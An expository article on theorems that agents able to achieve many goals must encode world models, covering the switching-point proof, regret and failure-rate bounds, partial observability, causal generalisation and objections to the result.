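For $p = 0.5$ and a goal depth of $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.071 if the failure rate is 0 and at most 0.10 if it is 0.5. If the failure rate is 0.9, the error is still at most 0.10 at a depth of 501. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its guarantee covers deep enough goals.

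### The switching point

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose that pulling a sticky handle opens a door with probability $p$. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals, and it must then pull the handle $N$ times. It achieves the first goal if the door opens at most $k$ times, and the second if the door opens more than $k$ times. Between pulls, the agent has to get back to the handle, which it can always do because it can reach every state. Each pull adds two sub-goals and the initial choice adds one, so $N$ pulls need a depth of $2N+1$. A depth of 101 allows 50 pulls.

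The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the likelier bet. The table shows the chances for $p = 0.3$ and ten tries.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than $k$ |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than $k$ |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most $k$ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most $k$ |

An optimal agent switches bets at $k = 3$, the median number of openings. A tester who knows nothing about the door can therefore estimate $p$ as 3/10. The tester only needs the agent's first action under each goal and never has to see anyone pull the handle.

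An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse bet if that bet's chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. In the table, the agent may therefore choose either bet at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, but must choose the better one at $k = 1$ and $k = 4$. It may switch at $k = 2$, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

The median is always within 1 of the mean, $Np$, so an optimal agent's switching point determines $p$ to within $1/N$, or 0.02 with 50 tries. The general formula gives 0.071 because it uses a looser inequality that holds for every failure rate. For an imperfect agent, the range of $k$ in which either bet is acceptable grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by $N$ leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. To halve the error, a tester needs about twice as many tries with an optimal agent and four times as many with an imperfect one. When the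 failure rate is small and the depth large, the error is of order $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

The agent does not need to know about rare outcomes. If the door opens once in a thousand pulls, there is a 95% chance that it stays shut for all 50 tries. An optimal agent then bets on "at most $k$" for every $k$, just as it would if the door never opened, so the tester's estimate is zero. The bets would differ only at about 700 tries, when at least one opening becomes more likely than none.

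### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next step. They prove that this agent's policy places no limit on any transition probability, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It behaves the same way whether two actions lead to the right room with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or of 0.2 and 0.1.

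The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any behaviour is compatible with any value of the probability $p$. An agent needs to know the size of a probability only when it has to compare different sequences of events, such as three failures in a row and one success.

### Does the agent have to succeed on every goal?

The proof uses only a small part of the class of goals. For each transition, it uses one pair of bets per value of $k$. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 50 tries the tester needs about 100,000 goals. The whole class is far larger, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

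Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler goals are enough. Each goal lets the agent choose between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. Suppose an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. Then the probability of success $p$ satisfies $p \le (1-p)^3$ and $p \ge (1-p)^4$, so it lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. With runs of up to $n$ tries, such comparisons determine $p$ to within an error of order $(\log n)/n$, even for a deterministic agent with a fixed failure rate below 1/2.

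Richens and colleagues used the same kind of goal in an experiment with a randomly generated environment. It had 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. At every depth tested, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the tester's mean error was often small.

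| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents with more training had lower average regret on deep goals, and the tester recovered more accurate models from them. As the depth $n$ at which agents kept their average regret to 0.04 increased, the models' error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem.

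Increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 barely reduced the error for a given agent, probably because the agents planned with a model estimated from their own experience, and questioning them could reveal only what that model contained. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the table.

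These agents had a model by design. The experiment shows that a tester can extract a model from an agent that fails some goals, but it doesn't show that a model-free agent would have learned one.

### Average regret and clear favourites

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem for average regret that allows policies to randomise. The tester draws a transition and a value of $k$ at random, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the agent's mean regret over these bets, again as a fraction of the best success rate. Because a randomising agent may have no single switching point, the tester instead adds up, over all values of $k$, the probability that the agent chooses "more than $k$". For an optimal agent, this probability is 1 when $k$ is below the median and 0 otherwise, so the sum equals the median.

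Low regret doesn't prevent mistakes on close bets. If one bet wins 51% of the time and the other 49%, choosing the worse one costs only 4% of the best success rate. If they win 90% and 10% of the time, the same mistake costs 89%. Nayebi therefore uses the margin, which is how far the better bet's chance of winning exceeds 1/2. For any cutoff $\mu$ between 0 and 1/2, the mean error over all transitions is at most

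$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\mu}{1-2\mu}} + \frac{1+2\mu}{4\mu}\,\bar{\delta} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The term with $\sqrt{N}$ covers bets with margins below $\mu$, where the agent may choose anything, and the term with $\bar{\delta}$ covers its mistakes on the rest. Raising $\mu$ puts more bets in the first group, but mistakes on the remaining ones then reduce the agent's performance more. For $N = 10{,}000$, $\bar{\delta} = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.25$, the two terms add up to about 0.032.

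If the average regret is fixed, the second term stays the same as $N$ grows, whereas under the worst-case assumption the error shrinks to zero for any fixed failure rate below 1. Nayebi also averages the error over transitions, so the agent may still be badly wrong about a few of them.

Randomisation weakens the worst-case theorem too. An agent that chooses every bet by coin toss wins half of the time, so its failure rate is at most 1/2, but the tester learns nothing from its choices. Cifuentes proves that the tester can recover the probabilities from an agent with any failure rate below 1/2. With 50 tries, $p = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.25, the error is at most about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for a deterministic agent.

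An agent may also have no use for much of its environment. A robot arm can pick up a block that has nothing on top of it, but may never need to know what happens when it grasps at empty air. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a theorem about partial models, which cover only the actions that reliably do what the agent intends. Their agent may also do badly on some tasks. Its success probability falls more than $\zeta$ short of the best on any given task with probability at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is below 1/2, the tester's error exceeds

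$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}} + \epsilon$$

with a probability that falls exponentially as $n\epsilon$ grows. For $n = 100$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the chance of an error above about 0.16 is at most 1.5%.

This result assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. That is doubtful for trained agents, whose failures often have a common cause. For example, an agent that misjudges how often a door opens will probably make the wrong bet at several neighbouring values of $k$.

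Khetarpal and colleagues also tested partial models in an experiment. A language model predicted the results of actions while a planner searched for a way to move three blocks together. The planner finished in about five steps when it considered only feasible actions, but hadn't finished after ten when it considered every action. The experiment shows that a partial model can be more useful for planning than a full one, though it doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers supplied the model.

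### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues leave open how partial observability affects their result. Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomised policies still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the handle and pull it, so wandering is as good as any other plan for these goals, and only the first action, which chooses the bet, requires knowledge.

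Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that it depends on how the goals are phrased. The goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success were rewarded less than fast success.

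In Nayebi's goals, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce certain observations. If an event is likelier than not, an optimal agent bets on it whether its probability is 60% or 90%, so these bets don't reveal the exact probability. The tester can estimate it more closely by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With $K$ lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most $2\bar{\delta} + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar{\delta}$ is the agent's average regret. For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.11.

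This recovers predictions about what the agent will observe, but not the hidden states behind them. Nayebi proves that low average regret also requires a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for opposite, confident bets. For example, suppose the agent reads a sign that is right 90% of the time, then enters a room that looks the same whatever the sign showed. If it keeps no record of the sign, it has to bet the same way after either message, and its regret averages 0.44 over the two cases.

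### New goals and new environments

An agent that can achieve every goal in one environment may still fail when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues call success with new goals task generalisation and success in new environments domain generalisation. They compare their theorem with *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), in which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model includes which parts of the environment affect which others.

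Transition probabilities do not always show which of two events causes the other. Suppose pressing a button both lights a lamp and rings a bell half of the time, and otherwise does neither. The button may light the lamp, which then triggers the bell, or it may ring the bell, which then triggers the lamp. If both events fall within one step, the transition probabilities are the same in either case, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which is true.

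Suppose there is also a lever, wired separately to the lamp and the bell, that sets off both 30% of the time. Somebody removes the lamp, and the agent has one attempt to ring the bell.

| Action | Lamp triggered the bell | Bell triggered the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pull the lever | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent should pull the lever in one version and press the button in the other. If it doesn't know which version it is in, the lowest regret it can guarantee is 0.12, which it achieves by pressing the button 40% of the time. Before the change, it had zero regret on every goal.

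The recovered probabilities contain some causal knowledge because, as Nayebi points out, they describe the effects of the agent's own actions, provided that choosing an action counts as intervening in the environment. But they don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent has two actions, and success depends on a hidden coin toss. In one version, the coin decides whether both actions would succeed or both would fail, and in another it decides which of the two would succeed. Each action succeeds half the time in both versions. But after a failure, the other action would also have failed in the first version and would have succeeded in the second.

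### What the theorem assumes

The assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other excludes environments where it could get trapped, for example behind a door that locks. In such an environment, the agent might not be able to go back and try again. The transition probabilities must also stay fixed, which excludes an adversary who changes the dynamics during play.

Without a deadline, an agent can achieve many goals with no knowledge of its environment. If it moves at random, it will eventually reach the kitchen, so its failure rate on that goal is zero. The agent needs knowledge for the bets, because it has to place them before it has tried anything. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and a new agent doesn't know which. If it has to bet on whether the door will open more than 25 times in 50 pulls, either bet is almost certain to lose in one of the two cases.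 With a few practice pulls, it could probably have learned which bet to choose.

The theorem is therefore about what an agent already knows when it receives a goal. An agent that starts without knowing its environment can still do well on tasks that leave time to learn. Richens and colleagues accept that when an agent can't feasibly learn an accurate model in advance, it will have to do some of its learning during the task.

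Knowing the dynamics also doesn't protect an agent against altered observations. The recovered probabilities describe what each action does in each state, and the theorem assumes that the agent sees the true state. An agent with every probability right may still choose the wrong action if an adversary makes it observe a different state.

### Is it a world model?

A well-known theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) supposedly showed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's policy is deterministic, so even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it recovers numbers that predict what the environment will do.

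Whether the agent itself has a world model in the usual sense is still debatable. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that the agent plans with the recovered probabilities, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A table listing the right bet for each of the 100,000 goals would pass the same test without predicting anything, though such a table is feasible only for a small set of goals, not for the entire class.

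The tester also supplies the list of states, so the method doesn't show how the agent represents its surroundings. Researchers who examine a network's internal activity may find knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal, for example in an agent that predicts well but plans badly. The recovered numbers approximate the truth only because the agent succeeds in the real environment. If the tester assumes only that the agent acts sensibly given its beliefs, the same questions recover those beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

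A more basic objection is that the bets already test knowledge of probabilities. An agent that always bets well on how many times a door will open in 50 tries can be expected to know how often it opens. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the goals are simple and that other sets of tasks would probably work too, but they leave finding those sets to future work. Until somebody finds them, the theorem applies most clearly to agents whose goals include such bets. Nayebi accepts a similar limit, because no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.
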